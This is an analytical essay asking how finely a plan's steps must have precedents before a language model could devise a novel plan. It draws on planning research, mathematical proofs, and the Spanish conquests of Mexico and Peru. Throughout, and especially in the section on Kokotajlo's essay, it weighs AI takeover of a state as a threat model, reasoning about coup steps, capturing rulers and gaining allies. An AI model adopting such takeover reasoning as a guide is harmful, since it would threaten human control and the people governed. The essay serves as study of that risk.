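# The granularity problem: at what level of detail must the steps of a new plan be familiar?

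## How the level of detail decides whether a plan looks familiar

A language model is a neural network that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict what comes next. Such models can write programs and prove theorems, but people who study the risks of AI disagree about whether one could also plan something large that nobody has done before, such as seizing control of a state. A plan here is a series of steps, and a step is one unit of the plan as somebody has chosen to describe it. A precedent is an earlier instance of a step, a sequence or a whole plan that a learner could have learned from. The granularity problem is that every step has a precedent if the plan is described in small enough steps, and also if it is described in large enough ones. It is therefore unclear what we can infer from precedents about a model's ability to come up with the plan.

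Doubters argue that a coup by new means has effects nobody has yet observed, and that the planner probably gets only one attempt. The planner therefore has to simulate, which means working out the state a step would produce before taking it. The state is everything about the situation that affects what the next steps will do. A commenter under Raemon's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), a LessWrong forum post, made the general claim that for hard tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over a country, most programs anyone can imagine writing would have to search through actions and evaluate their consequences. The commenter worried that such programs would be dangerous. Sceptics about language models use the same premise to argue that a text predictor will not succeed at such tasks.

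The reply is that almost every part of a new plan is already familiar. Someone plotting a coup can use bribery, forged orders or the seizure of a radio station, all of which have been tried before. Thousands of written accounts describe what happened, and a model that has learned from them can rely on consequences that other people observed. Only the composition is new, meaning the combination or order of the known parts. In the same thread, Richard Korzekwa would not have been surprised if a readable set of instructions could beat one particular chess expert at least once, and if a program could find those instructions just by noticing regularities in how that expert plays.

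But the same reply could be made about any plan. A coup consists of telephone calls, car journeys and signatures, and these consist of words and hand movements. At that level of detail, every plan is made of familiar steps, including plans that fail and plans for things that are impossible, so the familiarity of the steps cannot separate the plans a model could find from the ones it could not.

Large steps also make a plan look familiar too easily. "Gain allies, then take power" fits almost any successful takeover in history and most of the failed ones. A model that offers only this outline still has to work out who the allies are, what they want, and when to move against the people in charge. Those details come from refinement, which replaces a large step with the smaller steps that carry it out. Any plan can be called precedented if its steps are made small enough or large enough. For precedent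 to count as evidence, someone has to choose a level of detail in between and defend that choice, preferably before finding out whether the model succeeded.

### Familiar inferences in an open problem

An extreme example came from mathematics in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* recounts that Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis, about how evenly the prime numbers are spread, in 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it with the company's model, Claude, and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks mathematical arguments. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

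Lean checks proofs with a small piece of code called the kernel, which uses fundamental logical axioms to make sure that an argument has no gaps (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that the kernel accepted all 175,187 files of the proof, that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a separately written checker accepted about 1.47 million definitions and theorems. At the finest level of detail, then, nothing in the proof is new, because every inference is of a kind that Lean's users make every day.

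The outline also had a precedent. Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics in 1969, and Alpöge built on that argument. According to Hindustan Times, Stepanov relied on a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, presents the argument in three sentences, then as fourteen components, then file by file. The chain belongs to the middle of that range. The theorem had stayed open even though mathematicians had known the outline for 57 years and the elementary inferences for much longer.

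A much shorter version appeared five days after the release. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, puts it at about 76,000 lines for the same five theorems, resting on the same three axioms. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, who led the work, said he unrolled the definitions into one long flat proof, looked for things to simplify, and rolled the result up again; some parts needed entirely new arguments. So a very fine description can help somebody shorten a plan they already have, but it had not helped anyone find this one. A proof differs from a coup in most other ways, since no opponent reacts to it and software can check at once whether a step holds. The example therefore supports only the narrow point that familiar steps do not make a plan easy to find.

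### Counting what the steps leave open

Even when every action is familiar, a planner must still choose which actions to take and in what order. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each chosen from the same 1,000 known actions. There are 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ possible sequences. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the remaining possibilities, so singling out one sequence takes log₂(10⁶⁰), or about 199 bits. The planner has to get this information from somewhere, even if each action is as ordinary as opening a door.

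If each action is written as 50 smaller moves, the plan becomes 1,000 moves long and looks far more familiar. Suppose there are 32 possible small moves, and the first two moves of an action identify it. This is possible because there are 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible opening pairs, enough for all 1,000 actions. A learner that knows the actions can then predict the other 48 moves of each with certainty, or 960 of the plan's 1,000 moves. Its accuracy would be at least 96 per cent if it were scored move by move and given the correct moves so far. The other 40 moves identify the 20 actions, and choosing those actions still takes 199 bits. The total difficulty is therefore unchanged, but it is averaged over 1,000 moves instead of 20.

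The same calculation applies to coarser descriptions. If every sequence belongs to one of eight equally large outlines, such as "gain allies, then take power", choosing the outline takes 3 bits. Specifying the exact sequence within that outline takes the other 196.

Real plans are easier to find than the one in the toy example. Usually more than one sequence works, and if 10³⁰ of the 10⁶⁰ sequences reach the goal, finding one of them takes about 100 bits of information. Even a little knowledge also lets a planner rule out most actions at most points. If the situation narrows the 1,000 actions to four equally good candidates at every step, the plan takes 40 bits. With two candidates it takes 20, and a planner who guessed would be right about once in a million tries. How far a situation narrows the choice depends on both the step and its surroundings, and a list of known actions does not include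 this information.

### Familiar somewhere and familiar in context

Probability theory has an exact way to write this down. Let g be the goal, s the starting situation and a₁, a₂, …, aₙ the steps. The chain rule gives the probability that a model produces the whole plan as a product:

P(a₁, …, aₙ | g, s) = P(a₁ | g, s) × P(a₂ | g, s, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | g, s, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given", so each factor is the probability of one step given the goal, the starting situation and all the steps before it. When people call a step familiar, they mean its overall frequency, P(aᵢ), which does not appear in the product. Giving insulin is among the most familiar actions in medicine, but it can be fatal for a patient whose blood sugar is already low. A step is familiar somewhere if it has any precedents, and familiar in context if it has precedents in situations like the one in which the plan uses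 it. Only precedents in similar situations give a learner reason to make the step's factor large.

The probabilities of the steps multiply, so a very unlikely step makes the whole plan unlikely. A plan of twenty steps, each with a probability of 0.9, has about a 12 per cent chance of appearing. At 0.5 each, the chance is about one in a million. Now suppose nineteen steps have a probability of 0.9 and the other, though ordinary elsewhere, has a probability of one in a million at the point where the plan needs it. The plan's probability is then roughly one in seven million. Averaging the probabilities of the steps would hide the effect of that one unlikely step.

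The chain rule is an identity, so it holds at every level of detail. Dividing a plan into finer steps gives more factors, most of them close to 1, but leaves their product unchanged, provided the model and the plan are the same and only the description has changed. In that sense the chain rule answers the triviality objection, because splitting the steps cannot raise the product. However, the product is only the probability that the model *writes* the plan, and a model can assign high probability to a plan that fails.

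The level of detail matters again in learning, because a learner has to estimate each factor from a finite number of precedents, and the exact history of a long plan has never occurred before. The learner must therefore treat some situations as alike, and it can safely ignore any differences that are not part of the state. When giving insulin, for example, it can ignore the colour of the walls but not the patient's current blood sugar. If the chart shows a fresh reading, the learner only needs to recognise a familiar kind of case. If nobody has taken a reading, someone has to estimate the level from what the patient has eaten and been given since the last one, which again requires simulation, though on a small scale. A workable level of detail seems to be one at which the facts needed to choose the next step are available and of a kind that has come up before, but whether real plans have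 such a level is an empirical question.

### Three processes that go by the name of simulation

People who disagree about whether a model simulates often have different processes in mind.

In explicit search, a program holds a description of the state, applies a possible step to it by rule, and continues from the new state, going back when a branch leads nowhere. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) describe the usual form of these rules in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*. Each action has preconditions, which say when a planner can take it, and effects, which list what it makes true or false.

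A model can also write out the intermediate states as text. It describes what the situation will be after one step, and that description becomes part of the input from which it predicts what comes next. The model doesn't have to explore alternatives, and no separate program guarantees that the description is correct.

Finally, prediction can happen inside the network. The numbers that pass between its layers may encode what a step will lead to, even though the model prints only the step. From the output alone, an observer cannot tell whether the model predicted the step's result or recalled the step from memory.

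*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) compares setups that roughly match these processes. In one, models answer planning questions after seeing examples that contain only final answers. In another, they reason step by step in writing. In a third, they work as agents that can read and write files and are told to record which states they have visited. The match is rough because a model that answers directly may still predict states internally, and an agent that keeps a file of visited states is doing its search in writing.

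Written states are also weaker evidence of simulation than they look. In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) examined models that had learned to imitate the working of search programs. A significant fraction of the written working broke the search algorithm's rules, and some of this invalid working still led to correct answers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could effectively replace readable reasoning. So a model may not have used the plausible intermediate states it wrote, and it may have predicted states even when it wrote only an answer.

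### Who thinks which grain is enough

The most demanding position is that a model needs a precedent for something close to the whole plan. People usually associate this view with Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) described language models as doing "universal approximate retrieval", meaning that they reconstruct a probable continuation word by word rather than look up a stored text as a database would. His group tested this by disguising the names of the objects and actions in a planning problem while keeping its logic intact. The change makes no difference to a planning program, but the language models of the time did much worse, as one would expect if they had been relying on the wording of similar problems.

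Kambhampati's later statements are less strict than the position that carries his name. By 2025, "reasoning models", which get further training on written working that led to correct answers, had begun to solve some of the disguised problems. Kambhampati and colleagues described that training as compiling reasoning into retrieval. A checking program picks out the attempts that reach a right answer, and training makes such attempts more probable, so the model can produce directly what once needed a check. They left open whether the result still counts as retrieval. In July 2026 Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that his working hypothesis placed the models between pattern matching and reasoning, nearer to pattern matching. He said they absorb what the steps look like and combine them into a plausible result. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects this and holds that the company's model reasons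 as a person would.

If models stitch together steps from different sources, though, they don't need to have seen a similar whole plan. Kambhampati's 2026 hypothesis therefore requires familiarity at a finer level of detail than the strict retrieval view does. The results also favor a finer level. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open problem in geometry whose solution could not have been in its training text. A defender of the strict view could answer that the text contained *similar* proofs, but whether it did depends on the level of detail at which the proofs are compared.

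For researchers who study skill composition, it is enough that each step is familiar in context, even if the sequence is new. Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal gave this view a mathematical form in 2023, arguing that as models grow, they come to combine skills in too many ways for the training text to have contained every combination. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) applies a similar idea to reasoning. It sorts the sentences in models' written working into a small set of recurring types, such as doubting the previous step, confirming a result or announcing the next operation. It argues that a model can already make these moves before it is trained in reasoning, and that the training teaches it when to make them. That timing matters under the chain rule, where the probability of each step depends on the steps before it. However, these are moves in an argument,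 and further work is needed to show that the same holds for actions whose results depend on how the world responds.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, thinks that when the steps of a plan interact, familiar steps are not enough at any level of detail. Two steps interact when the way one is carried out changes whether the other works. For example, a patient's insulin dose depends on whether somebody gave them steroids that morning, so a library of correct doses for patients without steroids will mislead. LeCun concludes that a planner needs a world model, meaning whatever a system uses to predict how actions change the state. In the design he published in 2022, one module predicts the outcomes of possible actions and another picks the actions with the best predicted outcomes. He was still arguing in 2025 that language models alone would not reach human-level intelligence, and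 he left Meta around the end of that year to found a company that builds world models. The American radio programme Science Friday has reported a broader doubt among experts that systems that predict words will work well in a world that is not made of text.

LeCun makes two separate claims. The first is that a planner must predict states when steps interact, and the second is that a network trained on text has no means of predicting them. Valmeekam and colleagues lend some support to the first claim. They divided planning into knowing which actions exist and what they do, and ordering those actions to avoid undesirable interactions. They thought language models had an advantage in the first part but found the models of 2023 very bad at the second, which they attributed partly to a lack of combinatorial search. But someone who accepts that interaction requires prediction can still suspect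 that a large enough network learns to predict, and LeCun and the composition researchers disagree largely about whether it does.

Another view is that the difficulty lies in finding the plan, whatever its steps are like. Raemon's post is a fictionalised conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who asks the reader to imagine a list of all possible plans for curing cancer. Most of them do not work, but the list includes the good ones, and "the hard part lives in the choosing of the plans". Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, replied in the comments that rarity alone is no cause for alarm. Finding a plan that is one in a hundred takes 7 bits, finding one in ten billion takes 33, and an optimiser can supply either as long as something can tell good plans from bad. Oliver Habryka objected that judging plans takes too long. At ten hours per plan, judging a hundred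 million of them would take about 100,000 years. Steinhardt answered that judges can compare plans, and that a learner told which of two bad attempts is better can improve long before it produces a good one.

Both seem right, but about different situations, and the toy plan shows how much those situations differ. If the planner learns only at the end whether all 20 steps were right, it faces 10⁶⁰ possible sequences, far too many to search by sampling. If it gets feedback after each step, it needs at most 1,000 tries per step, or 20,000 in all. Such feedback helps more here than any degree of familiarity. High-stakes plans tend to lack it, because a failed step often rules out further tries, as it usually does for the plotters of a coup.

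Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, said in the same thread that nobody can write the full plan in advance in a large and chaotic world, because it would need a branch for every way each step might turn out. A planner can instead supply a way of choosing each step after seeing the result of the last. The planner then has to predict somewhat less, and whoever carries out the plan does much of the choosing.

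Anyone who wants to use a particular success or failure as evidence in this dispute therefore has to find out five things about it.

- What are the steps? The same conquest or chess game can support opposite conclusions at different grains, so the description has to stay fixed while one looks for precedents.
- Who chose them? An experimenter who cuts the 1,000 actions of the toy plan down to 30 useful ones has supplied about half of the 199 bits before the model begins.
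- Who supplied the order? If the model receives the right 20 actions, all different and in no order, 61 bits remain. If it receives them in order, none do.
- Did anyone compute the states in advance, or did the planner observe them as it went? A learner that sees the result of every step can get by with recognising situations. One that must commit to the whole plan beforehand cannot, unless the results are predictable from precedent.
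- Do the steps interact? Where they do not, precedents for the separate steps may carry over to the combination unchanged. Where they do, a step can have worked a thousand times and fail because of how somebody carried out the one before it.

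## The conquests of Mexico and Peru described at four levels of detail

People who think a small group could take over a state by new means sometimes point to the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He allied with peoples who resented Aztec rule, above all the Tlaxcalans, and in November he entered Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000 people. About a week later, by his own account, he took its ruler, Moctezuma, hostage. In 1520 he left for the coast to fight a larger Spanish force under Pánfilo de Narváez, sent by the governor of Cuba to arrest him. He won, and returned to a city in revolt. Moctezuma died, and the Spaniards fled at night with heavy losses. They recovered in Tlaxcala and took Tenochtitlan in August 1521, with about 1,000 Spaniards fighting beside tens of thousands of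 indigenous warriors, perhaps as many as 200,000.

Francisco Pizarro marched into Inca territory in 1532 with 168 men. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just defeated his brother in a civil war. Pizarro captured Atahualpa in an ambush at Cajamarca that November, gave orders through him for months and had him executed in 1533. He then occupied the capital, Cuzco, with the help of Inca factions and ruled through a puppet emperor. Fighting went on in Peru until 1572.

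No European had conquered an American empire before Cortés, so he had no precedent if a precedent has to cover the whole plan. By that standard, Pizarro did have one in Cortés's conquest of Mexico.

### One capture, four descriptions

Both conquests involved the capture of a ruler. The table describes each capture at four grains, from the largest steps to the smallest.

| Grain | Moctezuma, 1519 | Atahualpa, 1532 |
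|---|---|---|
| Overall strategy | Control an empire through its ruler, with help from his enemies | The same |
| Standard procedure | Arrive as a peaceful envoy, use an interpreter, seize the ruler, give orders through him | The same |
| Tactical act | Visit his palace with armed captains, accuse him of ordering an attack on Spaniards at the coast, threaten him until he moves to the Spanish quarters | Invite him to a town square, hide horsemen and gunners in the buildings around it, attack at a signal |
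| Bodily movement | Stand near him with a sword, walk beside his litter | Cut down the men carrying his litter, pull him off it, hold on to him |

The strategy had old precedents that were available to everyone. Rulers had been taking other rulers hostage for thousands of years, and the Aztecs and Incas had built their own empires through war and diplomacy.

The procedure was more specifically Spanish. In *Patterns in Early Spanish Overseas Expansion*, John Kicza (1992) traces it from the conquest of the Canary Islands through the Caribbean to the mainland. The standard approach was to capture the local headman and rule through him and the existing hierarchy. Kicza calls the seizures of Moctezuma and Atahualpa representative, and the Spanish chronicles do not treat them as great innovations. Any veteran of the Caribbean therefore had a precedent at this level of detail, while Moctezuma and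 Atahualpa probably had none for foreign guests kidnapping their host.

But the Caribbean headmen had led districts or parts of islands, while Moctezuma ruled millions of people. When Cortés tried the procedure, no Spaniard had seen whether an empire would obey a captive emperor as a village obeyed a captive chief. So although the step had been used elsewhere, it was only partly familiar in this context.

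The tactical acts had precedents too. In 1503 Nicolás de Ovando, the governor of Hispaniola, invited the chiefs of Xaragua to meet him and had his men attack them at a signal, much as Pizarro's men did at Cajamarca. But the details of each capture depended on the place. Cortés was already living in Moctezuma's city as a guest and could walk into the palace. Bernal Díaz del Castillo recalled in *The Memoirs of the Conquistador Bernal Diaz del Castillo* that the Spaniards prayed all night and that everyone then had orders to be ready to march at a moment's notice. Pizarro had a square with buildings to hide in. He could have taken the idea of an ambush from Ovando, but he could not learn from Ovando's example whether Atahualpa would come or how many of his attendants would be armed.

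At the level of bodily movement, everybody had precedents. Washington Irving's *The Life and Voyages of Christopher Columbus* describes how Spaniards on Hispaniola captured the chief Cotabanama. Cotabanama knocked aside one Spaniard's sword, threw the man on his back and was strangling him when other Spaniards arrived, seized the chief and tied him up. Aztec and Inca guards also knew how to grab and bind a man.

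If both sides had the same precedents at some level of detail, those precedents cannot explain why one side won. This is a reason to prefer a description at a level where their precedents differed. For the Spaniards and their opponents, that was mainly the level of procedure and, to a lesser degree, tactics, where the Spaniards knew things their opponents did not.

### Where the procedure came from

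*Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), by the historian Matthew Restall, makes the best-known argument that the conquests were routine. Its first chapter attacks the idea that a few exceptional men conquered America. Restall argues that Cortés followed procedures with roots in medieval Iberia, which Spaniards had settled on while conquering the Caribbean between 1492 and 1521. Conquistadors used legal formalities to make an invasion look lawful, such as reading the inhabitants a declaration of war. They also looked for local allies and interpreters, made public displays of violence and captured the ruler.

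Even Cortés's rebellion against his own superior followed a pattern. According to Kicza, expeditions normally repudiated the governor who had sponsored them once they realised they had found a rich territory. The members founded a town, and its council declared itself independent and sent an agent to Spain to ask for royal approval. Cortés's men did this at Veracruz. If Kicza is right, an expedition could decide on conquest after it had set out, so what looks afterwards like one long plan may have begun as a much smaller one.

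Cortés had fifteen years in the Caribbean to learn all this. He reached Hispaniola in 1504 and took part in the conquest of Cuba in 1511. *Cortés y el Derecho Prehispánico*, a Spanish study of those years, describes how he came to know the *guatiao*, a pact in which the two sides exchanged ceremonial gifts and, symbolically, their identities. Other Spaniards on Hispaniola had already exploited resentment of tribute. Francisco Roldán won over many Taíno chiefs by promising that the Spaniards would stop demanding tribute if the Taíno won, according to the magazine Natural History. In 1519, on the Mexican coast, Cortés urged the local chiefs to arrest Moctezuma's tax collectors. Whether or not he had Roldán in mind, the move had a precedent in the colony where he had lived.

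By 1532, Pizarro had spent more than twenty years in the Caribbean and Panama. He must also have heard what Cortés had done in Mexico, because the conquest had ended eleven years earlier, Cortés's letters about it were in print, and both men were in Spain in 1529. This isn't good evidence that he copied Cortés, because he could have learned the same procedure in the Caribbean.

A reviewer of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* accepted much of what Restall wrote about Columbus but thought Restall was "trying too hard" to present Cortés's actions as standard practice. Some of this disagreement may be about the level of detail. Cortés could have followed standard procedures in general and still have done things in 1520 and 1521 for which no procedure existed.

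Restall later went further and questioned whether Moctezuma was captured at all. Jorge Cañizares-Esguerra describes this new account in his review of Restall's 2018 book, *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, which has the same title as the book. In Restall's account, Moctezuma drew the Spaniards into the city, kept them near his zoo as curiosities, and was never a prisoner. The Tlaxcalans chose the route to Tenochtitlan and planned the massacre at Cholula on the way, and the Spanish captains, rather than Cortés, made the key decisions on the Spanish side. This is a minority reading of a much-studied event. If it is correct, the most famous use of the procedure is partly a story Cortés told afterwards, built from steps his readers would recognise.

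In *Los conquistadores*, Restall and Fernández-Armesto (2013) explain that conquistadors had to send the king reports of their merits, which served as applications for offices and pensions. These reports emphasized individual deeds and hardly mentioned the Africans and indigenous people who fought beside the Spaniards, although indigenous fighters outnumbered them in most conquests. Later histories drew on these reports, so anyone who learns from written precedents, as a language model does, will find the capture of rulers described at length and the work of the allies mostly missing.

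### The conquests as a precedent for takeover by AI

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about the future of AI, used both conquests as evidence in a 2020 essay for the research group AI Impacts. He also used the example of Afonso de Albuquerque, who by 1513 had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. In all three cases a small force won even though it had only somewhat better technology and cunning than its opponents, knew little about the region, and suffered from infighting. Kokotajlo concludes that a takeover by a small AI is less implausible than people sometimes think, since the AI would not need godlike technology.

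Kokotajlo argues that equipment was not enough by asking the reader to imagine that Cortés had given his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them and left. The warriors would have known the country far better than Cortés did, but Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico. He thinks they would have lacked strategic and diplomatic skill, which the Spaniards and Portuguese had because they had done similar things before. Pizarro "presumably" learned from Cortés, the Spaniards had conquered the Canaries, and the Portuguese had been taking ports around Africa for a century.

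So the explanation relies on precedent at the level of procedure. This complicates the comparison with AI, which has no experience of taking over. Kokotajlo acknowledges the problem and suggests that greater intelligence might bring the same benefits as experience. A model trained on histories might also get some of that experience second-hand, though it might miss what the conquistadors left out of their reports.

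Many readers objected that disease had defeated the American empires. Kokotajlo answered that smallpox reached Mexico only with the force sent to arrest Cortés, after Cortés had entered the capital and taken Moctezuma hostage. It also killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and it played no part in Albuquerque's success. Even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90 per cent, a force that took a region 10,000 times its size with the help of disease could still have taken one 1,000 times its size without it. Critics found this arithmetic too simple, because a society that loses so many people may also lose its chain of command, and its power then falls by much more than its population. Kokotajlo added a caveat limiting the conclusion to times of chaos, but withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories.

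The dates support Kokotajlo on the events of 1519. They support him less on the siege of 1521, since Moctezuma's successor had died of smallpox by then, and least on Peru, where an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor and his heir, setting off the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. The epidemics also matter to the granularity problem because they were not steps that Cortés or Pizarro took, so even the most detailed of the four descriptions leaves them out.

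The other objection concerns the allies. Jason Dyck's *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (2024) surveys eight recent books, several of which give indigenous people a much larger part in the fighting and the decisions. Restall now regrets the phrase "native allies", because it was often local leaders who formed the alliances. Stefan Rinke, another historian in the survey, regards the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war among Mesoamericans.

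Kokotajlo agrees that the allies were crucial and attributes much of the success to diplomacy. He imagines a war between people who have AI advisers and people who do not, which ends with the advisers somehow in power. This answers the objection that 500 men did not defeat an empire by themselves, but it leaves open who decided the order of the steps. If the Tlaxcalans chose the route and some of the targets, then part of the plan came from people who had fought the Aztecs for generations and knew the valley's politics. Someone who joins a war that others already want to fight needs to predict far less than someone who has to start one.

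### Expeditions that did the same things and failed

If the procedure explained the victories, it should have worked for other Spaniards, but it failed for Narváez. After losing to Cortés, he led an expedition to Florida in 1528. He marched inland with about 300 men, lost contact with his ships and at one point held a chief hostage. Four people from the expedition eventually reached Mexico on foot.

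Hernando de Soto is a better test, because he had been one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca and had watched the procedure succeed there. He landed in Florida in 1539 with about 600 men and more than 200 horses, far more than Pizarro had taken to Peru. He had an interpreter who had lived among the local people for years, and he regularly seized chiefs to make their subjects supply food and porters. In 1540 he took a chief named Tascalusa hostage and followed him into an ambush at the town of Mabila. De Soto died by the Mississippi in 1542, and about half of his men got back to Spanish territory. Neither inexperience nor a lack of horses or steel can explain the failure.

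Other veterans did no better when they tried again. Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's chief lieutenants, set out in 1534 to take the northern part of the Inca empire. Dyck relates that Alvarado's expedition made a disastrous crossing of the snowbound Andes and then found that Diego de Almagro, Pizarro's partner, had already founded a Spanish town at Quito. Cortés led later expeditions to Honduras and California, where, according to Cañizares-Esguerra's summary of Restall, he proved incompetent.

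Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada led two expeditions in Colombia, and only the first succeeded. According to Restall and Fernández-Armesto, about three quarters of his 800 Spaniards died on the way into the highlands in 1536 and 1537. The survivors then lived among the Muisca for two years and collected about 200,000 pesos of gold. Jiménez de Quesada played the Muisca chiefs off against one another, and sometimes captured and tortured them. In 1569 he set out again, with three decades more experience. This expedition found nothing comparable, and nearly 500 Spaniards and 1,500 indigenous people died.

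An expedition to the Río de la Plata comes closest to a controlled comparison. Kicza reports that most of its members, including the leader, Pedro de Mendoza, died within a year from disease, hunger and attacks. The survivors fled upriver to the Guaraní, who were under attack from their neighbours and saw the Spaniards as useful allies. There the Spaniards founded Asunción and prospered modestly. They had learned no new procedure in the meantime, but they were now among people who wanted their help.

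Most of what the list of steps leaves out is preconditions, and capturing a ruler has several. Many people must obey him, they must keep obeying while foreigners hold him, and they must have food or treasure worth demanding. In Peru, capturing one ruler gave Pizarro a hold on an empire, but in the south-east of North America a chief's authority reached only as far as the next chiefdom, so de Soto had to begin again every few days or weeks. Kicza notes that conquering expeditions had little success against desert, mountain and jungle peoples on the frontiers, and suggests that differences between colonies depended more on what the colonists found than on who they were.

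Central government cannot be the whole explanation, since the Muisca had none, but they had farms that could feed the invaders and chiefs willing to fight each other. A plan's preconditions can also stop being met once it is under way. While Cortés was at the coast in 1520, the men he had left in Tenochtitlan massacred Aztec nobles at a festival. The city rose, and its people stopped obeying Moctezuma, who was still a prisoner. His capture had been carried out exactly as before, but the later massacre destroyed the obedience that had made it useful.

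### Who gets counted

Had historians studied only Cortés and Pizarro, they could easily have taken the capture of rulers for the cause of the victories. De Soto and Narváez captured chiefs too. Suppose every expedition did so, whatever became of it. Then

P(success | capture) = P(success),

and learning that an expedition captured a ruler tells us nothing about how it ended. A step can be necessary for success and still have no value for predicting it.

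Kokotajlo denied that the examples were cherry-picked. He reasoned that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell, so he had not selected them from a long list of failed conquests. In *Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, which discusses Restall's book, Laura Tradii argues instead that Cortés and Pizarro did what dozens of conquistadors had done and "simply happened to be the ones who bumped into the most powerful empires".

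They are counting different things. The Spaniards conquered both of the largest empires, but expeditions that used the procedure had a mixed record, and nobody can give their success rate without a list of all of them. The count of empires supports a narrower claim than Kokotajlo's, that a state in which everyone depends on one ruler was unusually easy for these invaders to take. It also covers only two cases, and both included failed attempts. Two Spanish expeditions had reached the Mexican coast before Cortés without conquering anything, Cortés's first stay in Tenochtitlan ended in flight, and Alvarado's march failed inside Inca territory.

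### What the Spaniards had to work out on the way

Much of what decided the war in Mexico was a response to events. Cortés could not have planned to gain an army by defeating Narváez, because Narváez's army did not exist when Cortés landed. He surprised Narváez's camp at night and recruited the survivors. After the flight from Tenochtitlan, his expedition could have ended as Mendoza's nearly did, but the Tlaxcalans chose to take the Spaniards in and go on fighting the Aztecs, though some Tlaxcalans opposed this.

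The flight had also shown how exposed soldiers were on the causeways that joined the city to the shore, where Aztecs in canoes could attack them from both sides. Cortés had a shipwright, Martín López, build 13 brigantines, small ships with sails and oars. Porters carried the parts over the mountains to Texcoco, and labourers dug a canal to get the assembled ships to the lake. In the siege of 1521 the brigantines fought the canoes and helped cut off the city's food and water.

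Described in enough detail, even this had precedents. Spaniards had built brigantines for generations, and López had already built some for the lake during the first stay in the city. A few years earlier, Vasco Núñez de Balboa had made people carry ship timbers across the isthmus of Panama. The reason to combine these precedents here came from the retreat rather than from the precedents themselves. The Spaniards had suffered heavy losses in the retreat because they did not control the water.

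For most of the war, Cortés could see how one move turned out before choosing the next, so he could often rely on feedback instead of prediction. The ships required more prediction, because López had to start building them months before anyone could use them. They had to suit a shallow lake and needed a harbour. Texcoco, which became that harbour, still belonged to the Aztec alliance when López began cutting timber. Cortés gained the use of it because part of its ruling family changed sides.

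## Block stacking and Rubik's cube: when known moves combine without looking ahead

Capturing a ruler worked for Pizarro and failed for de Soto because it depended on conditions that a list of steps leaves out. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with finding sequences of actions, include such conditions in the description of every action. This lets them study exactly when familiar steps will work together, and they have proved the answer for a few kinds of problem.

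In their usual notation, a state is a list of facts. An action can be taken only if its preconditions are on that list, and its effects add facts to the list or delete them. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2006) describes a delivery problem this way. Driving a car from A to D requires the car to be at A, adds the fact that it is at D, and deletes the fact that it is at A. Loading a parcel into the car at A requires both to be there. To get the next state, a program removes the deleted facts, inserts the added ones and leaves the rest unchanged. This is the simplest form of simulation, and it is always right because the lists cover everything that happens in this small world.

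### Two easy goals that spoil each other

The best-known example of steps that interfere comes from the blocks world, where blocks stand on a table or on one another. A planner may move one block at a time. The block must be clear, meaning nothing is on top of it, and must go onto the table or another clear block. At the start, C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly after Gerald Sussman, who popularized it, although Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, credit Allen Brown with proposing it.

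Each goal is easy alone. To get A onto B, the planner moves C to the table and then moves A onto B. Getting B onto C takes only one move, because both blocks are clear at the start.

A planner runs into trouble if it finishes one goal before starting the other. If it starts by putting A on B, it has to take A off again before it can move B. This plan takes five moves: C to the table, A onto B, A back to the table, B onto C, and A onto B again. Starting with B on C takes seven moves, because it leaves A at the bottom of a stack of three, which the planner has to take apart to reach A. Tate (1975) observed in *Interacting Goals* that STRIPS, an early planning program, often produced longer plans than necessary when it repeated its attempts to achieve goals.

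The shortest plan has three moves.

| Move | Must be true before | Becomes true | Stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| C from A to the table | C is on A; C is clear | C is on the table; A is clear | C is on A |
| B from the table to C | B is on the table; B and C are clear | B is on C | B is on the table; C is clear |
| A from the table to B | A is on the table; A and B are clear | A is on B | A is on the table; B is clear |

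These are the same three moves that solve the two goals separately. The solution interleaves the two plans, as a University of Edinburgh tutorial points out. Of the six possible orders, the other five all break a precondition. So the planner already has every action it needs and lacks only the order, which takes log₂(6), or about 2.6 bits, to specify. The tutorial also divides each move into picking a block up and putting it down. These six steps are smaller and even more ordinary, but the two goals conflict exactly as before.

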